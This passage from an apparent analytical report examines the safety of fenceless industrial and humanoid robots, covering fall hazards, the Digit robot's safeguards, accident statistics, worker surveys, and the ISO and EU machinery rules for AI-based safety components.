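Outstretched arms enlarge the area a falling robot can hit. Digit 5 has a maximum reach of about 2.2 metres. If that is how high its hands can reach from the floor, they could land anywhere in a circle of about 15 square metres. This usually overestimates the reach because it treats the robot as a rigid pole, while a robot that goes limp folds up and lands closer to its feet. But a robot that stumbles forward before falling can land farther away, and a box it was carrying can slide outside the circle.

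A pole as tall as Digit 5 takes about 1.3 seconds to hit the floor from a lean of five degrees. Someone who keeps walking covers two metres in that time. With the same reaction time and margin as before, an immediate power cut would therefore require a protective distance of 4.9 metres, compared with 2.7 metres for the controlled stop. Most people would jump back from a falling robot, but designers cannot assume this when setting the distance.

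Relying on gentle contact is not an alternative, because a walking robot can fall on someone. Under the two-mass model, a light arm could carry at most 5.3 joules into a collision with a free hand. The average humanoid releases about 100 times that much energy when it falls, and Digit 5 releases more than 200 times as much. Prather and Keller add that all but two of the humanoid makers cover their robots in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic, and that a falling robot can trap whatever is underneath it.

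A humanoid torso on a stable wheeled base avoids most of this because it stays upright without power. Legged humanoids like Digit are less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Legs help a robot climb stairs, and Agility designed Digit 5's more human-like legs to lift heavy objects from low positions. A plant with flat floors and waist-high shelves might need neither ability.

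### When stopping is the wrong response

Fixed robots can have the same problem. If an arm is holding a 30-kilogram casting overhead with a vacuum gripper, and a stop also switches off the vacuum pump, the casting falls. A drop of 80 centimetres onto someone's head would deliver about 235 joules. Similarly, if an arm has trapped a hand against a bench, brakes that lock the arm in place also keep the hand trapped.

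Engineers can often solve such problems in the hardware. A gripper that closes by spring force holds the casting without power, and an arm can back off slightly before its brakes engage. But someone has to notice the problem first. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) recommends that engineers define an approved exit for each action, which is the state the robot should reach if it loses permission to continue. They should then withdraw permission at random moments and compare what the robot does with the approved exit. He also recommends recording how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors.

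A walking robot needs many ways to stop safely. If it is carrying a box and has both feet on the ground, it can put the box down and sit. With one foot in the air, it has to finish the step first, and on a ramp or next to a conveyor it may not have room to sit. Random testing is useful because it can catch the worst moment to stop, which may last only a fraction of a second in each step.

### A standard for robots that balance

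ISO is drafting a safety standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. Its title refers to "dynamically stable industrial mobile robots", and its scope does not mention humanoids. ISO defines these robots as ones that need active control to keep their balance and could become unstable without power. The definition covers robots that walk on two or four legs or balance on wheels, with any number of arms.

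The definition is based on the hazard, not the robot's appearance. A robot dog can collapse when it loses power, but a humanoid torso on a stable base cannot. In August 2026, China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 standards for humanoids by 2028. Its draft, by contrast, defines humanoids by their human-like form and abilities and their use of AI, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). That makes sense for a plan that also covers ethics, interfaces and tests of ability, but it puts robots that can fall in the same category as those that can't.

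The ISO draft applies only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It excludes robots that a person steers continuously, robots that people ride or wear, robots that handle loads such as molten metal or acid, and work in extreme conditions such as freezers. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2 will cover its integration into a workplace, so for now integrators have no dedicated standard for the layout around a robot that can fall.

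ISO has begun consulting the responsible committee on the draft, and its wider membership still has to comment and vote before final approval. In early December 2026, Robotics & Automation News reported that international safety standards for humanoids were still in development. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule. If the group keeps to it, the standard will appear around mid-2028.

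According to Novanta, the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This leaves room for new designs but makes good tests essential. For example, a rule that a robot must stop without falling means little until someone specifies the floor, load, walking speed and number of attempts.

Prather and Keller found that stability tests were missing. Most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable without power, and the group concluded that safety tests were most urgently needed for stability. Without agreed tests, a buyer can't easily compare how well two robots stay upright when pushed or on a slippery floor. The group proposed that ASTM, a standards body known for its test methods, develop the tests, that IEEE develop measures of performance, and that ISO set the safety thresholds.

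The study identified two other gaps. The first is the lack of a shared classification system that links a type of humanoid and its job to the rules that apply, so different standards bodies could issue conflicting requirements. The second concerns human behaviour. People tend to credit a lifelike machine with more understanding than it has. An operator is more likely to assume that a humanoid has seen her than that a bare arm has, so she might walk close in front of the humanoid.

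Research has not filled these gaps either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards. It also found that standards lagged behind the technology.

### Digit's years behind barriers

A protective device can cause a walking robot to fall. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the third generation of its Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but if the robot lost its connection to the controller, it fell. A machine should stop when it loses the signal, and doing so would have been correct for a fixed arm.

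Agility then moved the safety controller inside the robot. The controller can step in if the main control system has a software fault or makes a bad decision. The company also added the category 1 stop, which brings Digit to rest before the power goes off or when communication fails, and a control pendant so the customer's staff can intervene.

According to heise, the safety functions in this controller meet performance level d. That rating supports the claim that the controller will reliably send a stop command, but it does not show that the robot will stay upright while stopping, which also depends on its motors, joints and balance software.

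Agility did not consider these measures sufficient to protect people nearby, and every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive describes the barriers as about waist high. They keep people at a distance, but a 1.8-metre robot could fall over a barrier of that height, so it has to stand far enough from the robot to prevent this.

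Digit's work is repetitive. At a GXO logistics warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it lifts plastic boxes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. Robotics and Automation News reported in November 2025 that it had moved more than 100,000 of them. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports an Agility executive's claim that one Digit at a Schaeffler car-parts factory in South Carolina loads parts into an industrial washer faster than the washer can clean them.

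By September 2026, Agility was operating at nine customer sites, including a Toyota plant in Canada, and had logged more than 65,000 hours. These hours are some evidence of whether Digit can do the work, but little evidence of whether people could safely stand next to it. Even if no dangerous failure had occurred, the true rate could still be as high as one per 22,000 hours or so, while level d requires fewer than one per million hours. Digit also rarely had to react to anyone, because the barriers kept people away from it.

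### Taking the barriers away

Agility has a strong commercial reason to remove the barriers. Its business chief, Daniel Diez, told Claims Journal that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a 10 by 20 plexiglass enclosure. If he meant feet, 150 enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres.

The company unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 and says it will work without fences. It calls the goal "cooperative safety", meaning that robots and people share a space but stay a safe distance apart. This is closer to speed and separation monitoring than to a person and a robot assembling something together. Digit 5 uses sensors and AI software to detect people, and it signals with lights and sounds before it moves. When someone approaches, it moves out of the way, stops or sits down, depending on the situation. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann,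 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

Sitting down is a sensible response to the fall problem, because a seated robot cannot fall far and relies much less on its motors to stay upright. But sitting down takes time, and an operator who comes round a corner two metres away is already closer than the 2.7 metres needed in the earlier example. Digit 5 would have to walk more slowly near blind corners or receive a warning from sensors elsewhere in the building.

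The robot also has to detect people. NVIDIA supplies the computer and safety software for Digit's human detection, and as with any learned detector, the question is how to prove that it works. Agility wants the coming standard for AI in safety functions to require measured detection performance and continued monitoring after a robot enters service. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that an independent safety controller on the robot can intervene without a cloud connection. However, it can react to people only if something detects them.

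FORT Robotics, which specialises in safety controls for machines, is adding protection from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a human manager stop a robot, and systems that give Digit information beyond what its own sensors detect. According to Robotics and Automation News, FORT also makes a wearable emergency stop that sends a certified stop command from up to 200 metres away.

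A pendant helps when a robot behaves strangely and someone has time to react. It is a poor defence against a 1.3-second fall, because the person holding it has to notice the danger and press the button. Sensors on the building could do more, for example by reporting someone behind a corner. A command from either the pendant or the sensors has to trigger a controlled stop, and so does a broken radio link. Otherwise these external safeguards could repeat the fault of Digit's early external controller.

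Customers will have to wait until 2027 to try the new robot. In August 2026, Ticong reported that customers would get early units in December. After the September launch, Koetsier reported that the robot would ship in 2027. The latest and most detailed schedule, from MoveTheNeedle.news on 11 November, puts early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability at the end of that year. This fits GXO's plans to start using Digit 4 at two more warehouses in early 2027 and switch to Digit 5 later.

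The approvals Agility cites come from a narrower kind of check. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that a nationally recognised testing laboratory carried out a field inspection of Digit at an online retailer's warehouse, and that Digit passed. OSHA recognises such laboratories as competent to test products but does not inspect the robot itself. A field inspection covers equipment as installed at one site, and Agility's deployed robots have all worked behind barriers. Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* also lists standards that the company built Digit to meet, including ISO 10218. This list is the company's statement about its design, not a certificate from an outside body.

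None of this shows that Digit 5 can work safely among people. Agility's chief executive told McKinsey that the company had solved cooperative safety, but in November 2026 MoveTheNeedle.news still described it as a development objective. Agility's orders for Digit 5, worth more than $300 million, also depend on the robot having agreed features and meeting agreed specifications.

### Other humanoids in factories

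The Californian company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had run for more than 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. These totals do not show how close people came to the robots.

Other makers are mostly still planning. Boston Dynamics, which the carmaker Hyundai owns, expects to move to large-scale production of humanoids for industrial work, according to *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026). The Italian company Generative Bionics will begin testing its robot in a working shipyard in early 2027. The robot is covered in a skin that senses touch, pressure and nearby objects. This could help it detect a person its cameras have missed, but would not stop it from falling.

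In June 2026, China's government launched a programme to get humanoids into regular use in selected settings by the end of the year and to build the capacity to deploy them by the ten thousand. On this schedule, large deployments could begin well before the standards planned for 2028. Xinhua notes that reflections and dust in factories can disrupt the robots' perception.

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure, sued the company in a US federal court. According to CNBC, he alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations false. His warning concerns the force of the robot's movements, a hazard that would remain even if the robot never fell.

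## What has happened where fences came down?

Fixed robot arms have worked without fences for years, but the injury record can't yet show whether removing a fence makes work more dangerous. Accident reports often leave out whether there was a fence, and the main studies don't include how many hours people spent near the robots. The reports do show that many accidents happened when someone reached in to clear a jam, check a part or repair something.

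### Deaths

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each description and kept only the cases that clearly involved a robot. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. Of these, 34 involved a stationary robot, and in 32 of the 41 the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power.

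At least 24 of the 41 people died while someone was doing maintenance on the robot. Seventeen descriptions include the type of maintenance, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. One worker had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the injection moulding machine ran its next cycle. Another was pulling debris out of a laser-guided forklift when it started up again.

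Ten descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or curtain. The other 31 robots may have had fences too, which a short description can easily leave out. Layne thinks most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, which usually stand in cages. If so, most of the people he counted probably died despite a fence, after going inside while the machine still had power.

The count depends heavily on definitions. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) gives an earlier figure from the same institute, 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne's total is a third lower, although it covers two more years. The census has no code for robots, so researchers must choose their own search words and decide what counts. Layne believes he missed some deaths, such as any described with the word "manipulator" instead of "robot". NIOSH's current overview, *Robotics in the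 Workplace*, cites his study.

Nineteen of the 41 deaths occurred in the first half of the period and 22 in the second. Meanwhile, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If American factories followed a similar trend, deaths per robot fell considerably. That is encouraging for industrial robots in general, but robots without fences were probably a small minority for most of the period, so these figures are weak evidence of how safe they are.

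A recent case from Japan fits the older pattern. In June 2025, a temporary worker running a welding line at a vehicle-industry plant leaned between a transfer robot and a welding fixture to check the equipment. The robot trapped the worker, who died in January 2026, according to the Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)*, a regional list of fatal accidents. The entry does not record whether there was a fence.

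### Injuries

American employers have to report amputations and hospital admissions to OSHA. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the typical injuries were amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 and mostly broke legs and feet.

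According to Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, the causes that the study identified include guards that were missing or easy to bypass, power left on during maintenance, and collision detection that could not pick out a single limb. Nearly half of the injuries from stationary robots were to hands and fingers. This matters for cells without fences because an ankle-height scanner cannot locate an operator's fingers.

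*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019, drawn from government statistics and investigation reports. The robot caught or crushed part of a person's body in 52% of them and collided with someone in 36%. Hands and fingers were injured most often (31%), followed by the head and face (24%).

About 43% of the Korean accidents happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The remaining 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but Lee and colleagues explain that these accidents involved abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot, or checking whether the products were in order. In other cases, the robot started suddenly while someone was dealing with an emergency.

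Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour, but poor design can lead to such behaviour. If a gripper jams three times a shift and a proper restart takes ten minutes, the integrator should expect someone to reach in without stopping the robot. The researchers also criticise the risk assessments they examined at three electronics plants for omitting operators' personal traits and state of mind. The assessments listed 70 hazards in total, nearly all of them mechanical, electrical, ergonomic or managerial. In two of the three installations, people worked less than two metres from the robot with no barrier between them.

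Force-limited arms can cause injuries too. Hamrikova and colleagues describe an accident at a Moscow chess tournament, where a robot arm broke a seven-year-old's finger. The supplier said the arm had force limiting and should have stopped on contact. Hamrikova and colleagues blame a rigid gripper, a lack of sensors to detect people and an inadequate risk assessment. An integrator could make the same three mistakes in a factory.

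### Counting the robots without fences

The best evidence on fences comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state insurer's files and had three reviewers read each of 2,399 possible cases. They confirmed 1,076 claims as robot-related. Most were minor, and 85% of the workers missed a week of work or less, but six were left permanently unable to work and one died.

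The robot had no cage in 336 claims and had one in 150. In the other 590, the reviewers could not tell. The balance between the two groups depends entirely on those unknown cases:

| Assumption about the 590 unknown claims | Without a cage | With a cage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 336 | 150 | 2.2 |
| All had a cage | 336 | 740 | 0.5 |
| None had a cage | 926 | 150 | 6.2 |

Some of the 336 claims also involve mobile robots, such as an automated vehicle that ran over a worker's hand, rather than fenceless arms. Of all 1,076 claims, 222 came from overexertion, often from lifting parts or pushing equipment, and 114 from falls, slips and trips. In another 165, the person bumped into an object instead of being struck by one. At least 202 of the robots had no power at the time. Suresh and colleagues don't break these figures down by whether the robot was caged, so the number of people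 hurt by a moving arm in an open cell is unknown.

The paper's summary classes 75.7% of the claims as involving "robotic arms for collaborative applications", but that figure is not the share of injuries that cobots caused. The reviewers assigned the label by task, such as assembly, material handling or welding, and not by type of arm, so it could include a welder hurt by a conventional robot. At least 479 of the 815 claims with this label came from installations that the reviewers did not identify as uncaged.

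Temporary workers deserve more attention than they usually get. Agency staff at manufacturing sites made 98 of the Ohio claims, about one in eleven, and the worker who died in Shizuoka was also from an agency. Suresh and colleagues point out that temporary workers often know the workplace less well and receive too little safety training. A cell that depends on people knowing where they may stand is therefore poorly suited to someone on their first day.

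### Why there is no injury rate

To compare two kinds of cell, a researcher has to divide the number of injuries N by the hours of exposure H:

rate = N/H

Suresh and colleagues could not calculate even a per-worker injury rate, because they lacked reliable employee numbers for every company. Ohio had 2.2 times as many injuries without a cage as with one, excluding the unknown claims. Uncaged robots would be safer only if people spent more than 2.2 times as many hours near them as near caged robots.

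The comparison also depends on which hours are counted. Suppose the operator of a fenced lathe cell goes inside for ten minutes of each eight-hour shift to clear jams, while the operator of an open cell is near the arm for the whole shift. If both cells injure one person in ten years, they are equally dangerous per shift, but the fenced cell is 48 times as dangerous per hour spent near the robot. A plant deciding whether to remove a fence should look at injuries per shift, because removing it increases the time people spend near the arm.

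Comparisons between countries and between years have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues report that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, but a country with more robots can expect more accidents even if each robot is just as safe. In Ohio, claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues plausibly suggest that better safety standards contributed, but the decline could also reflect fewer people working near robots, and the pandemic disrupted production in the study's last year.

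Missing reports make the counts too low. The Ohio fund insures about two-thirds of the state's workers but leaves out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves and may well have many of the robots. Some workers also don't file claims because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system.

Underreporting distorts the ratio between caged and uncaged robots only if some kinds of injury go unreported more often than others, which is probably the case. An amputation is hard to hide, but a worker may never report a bruise from a force-limited arm. OSHA's severe-injury reports would miss such bruises altogether. If, hypothetically, workers reported 90% of injuries from caged robots and 30% of those from uncaged ones, the true ratio would be 6.7 instead of 2.2.

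Better records would not be hard to design. Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number to injury reports, and Layne notes that the US statistics agency was considering a separate code for robots. A yes-or-no box for whether the robot was fenced would resolve much of the uncertainty in the Ohio data. Exposure is harder to measure, but safety scanners already detect people entering their zones, so plants could log each entry and the time until the zone is clear.

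### What shared work does to people

Injury figures don't measure most of what it is like to work beside a robot. EU-OSHA reports that in its OSH Pulse survey, cobots were associated with more intense work, less autonomy, more surveillance and more people working alone.

A survey like this can show that two things occur together, but not that one caused the other. A factory under pressure to produce more may buy robots, speed up its lines and monitor its staff more closely. Its workers would then report more pressure even if the robots had no effect. But some of the associations have an obvious mechanism. For example, if a robot arm replaces one of two people at a bench, the other person works alone.

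A camera that measures an operator's distance from the arm can also be used to monitor how often she leaves her place. Bajrami and colleagues used a camera in a field test to record where people stood, and they describe possible additions, including posture scoring and gaze tracking to measure attention. Either could make work safer or less tiring, but a manager could use the same data to judge the operator's performance. The researchers suggest processing images on the device without keeping the originals. This would give the operator some privacy, but a record of her positions and attention could still identify her if only one person works at the cell.

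Robots can also make work physically easier. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study in which exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%. The study covers industrial robots in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of working without fences. It also doesn't contradict EU-OSHA's survey, since a job can involve less lifting and still become faster and lonelier.

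Stress and trust are harder to study. EU-OSHA warns that repeated false alarms and malfunctions can leave people anxious and distracted, while too much trust can make them less watchful. Both could happen in the lathe cell. If the arm keeps stopping for no visible reason, the operator may come to assume that its stops are false alarms. If it has always stopped for her, she may lean across its path without looking when a trolley is hiding her from the scanner. EU-OSHA lists these as hazards to assess but gives no figures for how often they occur.

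Researchers can test whether unpredictable robots stress people by having the same people work beside an arm that repeats one path and an arm that keeps changing its path, in random order. They can then compare heart rate, mistakes and the distance people keep from each arm. A survey would have trouble separating cause from effect, because someone who is already stressed may find the same robot less predictable. NIOSH's research programme includes work on how a robot's design affects people's behaviour and sense of safety. The question matters especially for learned controllers, because they may plan a new path for every part.

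Overtrust is especially hard to reproduce in a laboratory, where participants can assume that the researchers won't let a robot injure them. Accident reports are not a good substitute. Readers can't tell from the Shizuoka report whether the worker trusted the robot to stay still, was in a hurry, or didn't know that it could move.

### How common shared work really is

Lucas and colleagues report more than four million industrial robots installed worldwide as of 2023. Omdia estimates that nearly 150,000 collaborative robots (cobots) shipped in 2025, less than 4% of that stock. One year's shipments do not show how many cobots are in use, but they suggest that conventional robots still far outnumber them. ÖAW-ITA's *Cobots* (2023), a briefing for the Austrian parliament, likewise describes most industrial robots as still standing in their own safety zones. It adds that cobots are cheaper, more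 flexible and easier to program, which makes them attractive to small companies.

Sales figures also overstate how much people and robots work together. A plant can buy a force-limited arm because it is easy to program, then put it behind a fence, although a conventional arm with a scanner can also work without a fence and not appear in the cobot statistics. Even in open cells, the International Federation of Robotics classes most shared work as only coexistence. The review *OSH related risks and opportunities for industrial human-robot interaction* distinguishes this from cooperation on a common goal and from full collaboration, in which the person and robot have to coordinate each step.

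The European survey, in which 10% of industrial workers reported cobots at their workplace, is a better guide to how common cobots are than Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025). The Fraunhofer report's text says that 71% of participants already deploy stationary cobots, but that figure includes pilot tests, and the question printed with the chart was about how likely their facility was to invest in fenceless robots within the next two years. People who answer a survey about robot safety are also more likely than others to work with robots.

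### What holds plants back

Two surveys of professionals help explain the slow spread. Bauernhansl, Huber and Kraus (2025) asked German integrators about collaborative robots, and Bajrami and colleagues report the results. Of the respondents, 75% said that safety standards limit the robots' performance, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often. Of all the implementation problems they reported, 43.8% concerned the risk assessment, which they found slow and largely subjective. (This is a share of problems, so it does not mean that 43.8% of integrators had trouble with it.)

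For the other survey, Fraunhofer IPA's, El-Shamouty and Sompura questioned 203 professionals across Europe in the winter of 2024 and interviewed 20 people at robot makers, integrators and user companies. Safety was the most common concern about every type of robot covered, ahead of cost and cycle time. Among those with experience of risk assessment, 53% considered current safety technology inadequate for fenceless robots. Their main reasons were that it costs too much for what it delivers, senses too little of its surroundings, and works poorly with some parts and tools.

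Interviewees estimated that safety compliance can take more than 20% of the engineering effort for a fenceless application in a large company, with much of it spent assessing and reducing risks. This effort weakens quick setup as one of the main reasons for choosing a cobot, since an arm that a small company can program in an afternoon may still need weeks of safety work.

Fifty people answered the question about what makes risk assessment difficult. Of these, 72% agreed that data and tools were lacking, 66% that safety was hard to reconcile with production goals, and 60% that experts were scarce or expensive. With so few answers, each figure has a margin of error of about 12 to 14 percentage points even if the participants were a random sample, so the order of the three could easily be different.

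In the German survey, 66% of respondents said that safety-relevant data would help them with risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use such data to reassess a cell already in operation. According to the survey, this is because nobody has convincingly demonstrated the benefit. The companies in the Fraunhofer IPA field test were also reluctant. Another reason may be that a reassessment could lead to either a faster or a slower robot. Unused space in a protective zone could allow a higher speed, but the plant would have to slow the robot down if the data showed people regularly leaning over the scanner's beam.

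The two surveys are less independent than they look. Bauernhansl, Huber and Kraus also edited Fraunhofer IPA's study, and Kraus is one of the researchers behind the field test. The institute also has a stake in the answers, because *CARA* (El-Shamouty, Sompura and Jacobs, 2024) presents software that simplifies and partly automates risk assessment. The findings are still worth considering, and integrators' complaints about slow assessments are consistent with the 52 minutes that a single contact test can take. But the finding that 79% of participants want a tool to guide them through risk assessment is weak evidence that they would pay for one.

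### Strict rules or weak technology

The German figures suggest that standards are too strict, and the European figures suggest that the technology is not good enough. The same integrator could easily agree with both, because if a standard requires a very reliable sensor and the only suitable one is expensive, she can blame either the standard or the industry's prices.

Any speed limit that protects people will reduce output somewhat, so the limits may be right even though 75% of integrators find the standards limiting. The case for loosening them depends on whether people would be protected equally well, and for contact forces the evidence is mixed. In the tests by Kirschner and colleagues, the two-mass model was mostly too strict for a person's back but not strict enough for a trapped hand. Loosening all the limits would protect trapped hands even less.

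Technology is the bigger obstacle to shortening protective distances and avoiding needless stops. ISO/TS 15066 already permits shorter distances when a person is moving slowly, but few cells have the certified sensors this requires. In Fraunhofer IPA's survey, 22% of the experts who answered in their own words asked for AI sensors that can tell people from objects, and 54% of respondents saw high potential in predicting what people will do. These are still hopes, because the learned detectors tested so far miss people too often.

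The complaint about slow and subjective risk assessments is better founded, and better tools and published examples could reduce the work without lowering any limit. Some experts interviewed by Fraunhofer IPA want to go further and focus on how people are likely to behave instead of on theoretical scenarios. That would save time, but it is risky because much of the harm in the accident record came during jams, checks and repairs, which are easy to overlook when planning for a normal shift. An assessment limited to likely behaviour might well have left out a worker who climbed on top of a robot to look for tools.

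## What does the law require, and who answers for an accident?

Neither EU law nor US federal law requires an integrator to follow the technical standard ISO 10218. Most do anyway, because it is the easiest way to show that a robot cell is lawful. An integrator who doesn't follow it has to show by other means that the cell is safe, possibly in court after someone has been hurt.

### How a voluntary standard gets legal force

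In the EU, the law sets safety goals and leaves most technical detail to standards. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Under the regulation, for example, a fault in the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, and a machine must not drop what it is holding. The regulation does not specify how much pressure a robot may put on a person's hand or how to calculate a protective distance.

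Those details come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies adopt at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, 19 months after ISO published it. But the listing is under the old directive and lapses with the rest of the list on 20 January 2027. ISO 10218 needs a new listing under the Machinery Regulation to keep its legal effect. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a summary by the construction equipment industry's association, CECE, reports that the Commission wants to carry over the vast majority of existing standards. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of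 the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) add that it will attach restrictions where necessary, particularly for new requirements such as AI safety. ISO 10218 will therefore probably keep its legal status for conventional protection, but may not have the same status for protection that relies on machine learning.

For most machines, the manufacturer checks its own work. It assesses the risks, compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. A robot arm sold alone usually counts as partly completed machinery, so its maker supplies a narrower declaration and assembly instructions. The integrator then signs the declaration of conformity for the finished cell. A plant that builds a cell for its own use counts as the manufacturer and must do the same.

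Whether the law requires fences is still under discussion. At the same meeting, France argued that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for machine risk assessment, conflicts with the Machinery Regulation. The draft would allow other solutions where guards are impractical, but France reads the regulation's requirement on moving parts as demanding physical barriers. Some participants replied that guards should not be the only lawful solution. The minutes do not mention robots, and ISO 10218 accepts robot cells without fences. Still, a strict reading of the regulation could make such cells harder to justify.

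### What the maker and the integrator each have to do

ISO 10218 has two parts. Part 1 sets requirements for the maker's design of the arm and its controls. Part 2 is for the integrator, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the cell's whole life, from design and commissioning to maintenance and disposal. Part 2 also covers hazards from jobs such as laser cutting or welding.

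Both parts are now much more explicit about safety functions. Nelson Shea reports that Part 1 requires more than 20, compared with just a few in 2011, and that every robot maker has gaps to close. For integrators, IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that Part 2 largely replaces the old general requirement of level d with a list of almost every conceivable safety function, each with its own default level. The list includes:

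| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions when someone presses a button | c |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous functions that a safeguard controls, for example when a scanner detects someone | d |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop when a technician lets go of a switch she has to hold | d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second | d |

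The emergency stop is allowed up to three dangerous failures per million hours, three times the limit for level d. This is reasonable because the emergency stop is a backup that works only if a person notices the danger, while people rely on the protective stop every time they approach the robot.

An integrator can use the default level or justify a different one with a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex with these levels informative, but IDEC, which makes safety switches, lists it as normative, or binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. Either way, an integrator who chooses a lower level should expect to explain why.

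The new edition also reduces some demands. The very weak Class I robots usually need only level b for their controls. The edition also adds a separate normal stop for uses such as the end of a shift. This stop must not release the load, and it should discourage operators from using the emergency stop for routine pauses.

The rules for collaborative applications gained legal weight when they moved from ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2 of ISO 10218, because a listed standard gives integrators a presumption of conformity that a technical specification does not. The force and pressure limits carry less weight because they are in an annex that is only guidance.

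Both parts now cover cybersecurity, because an attacker who raises a speed limit over the network can remove the operator's protection without entering the building. The Machinery Regulation goes further and requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks and machines to record changes to their software. Manufacturers must also make it possible to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

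*Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the machine tool industry association CECIMO, asked the European Commission to postpone the regulation's cybersecurity duties until December 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the cybersecurity of digital products, applies from then, and the industry objects to preparing for two sets of rules in quick succession. In April 2026, the Commission said it did not foresee a delay.

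### When a safety component learns

The Machinery Regulation treats AI that protects people more strictly than AI that only does the robot's task. Part A of its Annex I lists six product categories that always need an outside check. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another covers machines with built-in systems that behave this way and perform a safety function, though only those systems need the check.

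The check comes from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products. The manufacturer can choose among three procedures:

- The notified body examines a sample or design, and the manufacturer makes sure that every later unit matches it.
- The notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system for design and production.
- The notified body examines one individual machine, which suits a cell that an integrator builds only once.

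For the lathe cell, the result depends on what each part does:

| Part of the cell | Who has to assess it |
|---|---|
| The whole cell, with a learned controller that only plans grasps | The integrator |
| A safety laser scanner sold separately | Its maker, if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
| A self-evolving person detector sold separately | A notified body |
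| A self-evolving person detector built into the cell | A notified body, for the detector only |

The term "self-evolving" is difficult to apply because developers train most neural networks once and then freeze them, after which they do not evolve in the ordinary sense. The testing company Intertek (2025) favours a broader reading, based on what the system can do as well as when it learned. Under this reading, a system trained before delivery could count if its design lets it adapt its behaviour based on that training. Intertek sells assessments, so a broad reading would bring it more work, but its interpretation is at least cautious.

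Whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving may matter little for a detector sold separately. The product is a device for detecting people either way, and a notified body must assess such devices unless harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. No finished standard settles how to prove that a learned detector is reliable enough. The definition matters much more for a detector built into a machine. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, the integrator could assess one without any outside check, even though failing to detect a person would be just as dangerous.

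Official guidance has not resolved this. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of its guide on 5 November 2026, including one on cybersecurity, but the drafters had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI in safety functions. The official guide will not be binding. IBF Solutions also reports that industry groups have asked for the AI procedures to start at least 24 months after the work on interpretation is finished. Their point about timing is fair, because a manufacturer can't easily prepare for a category whose boundaries are unclear.

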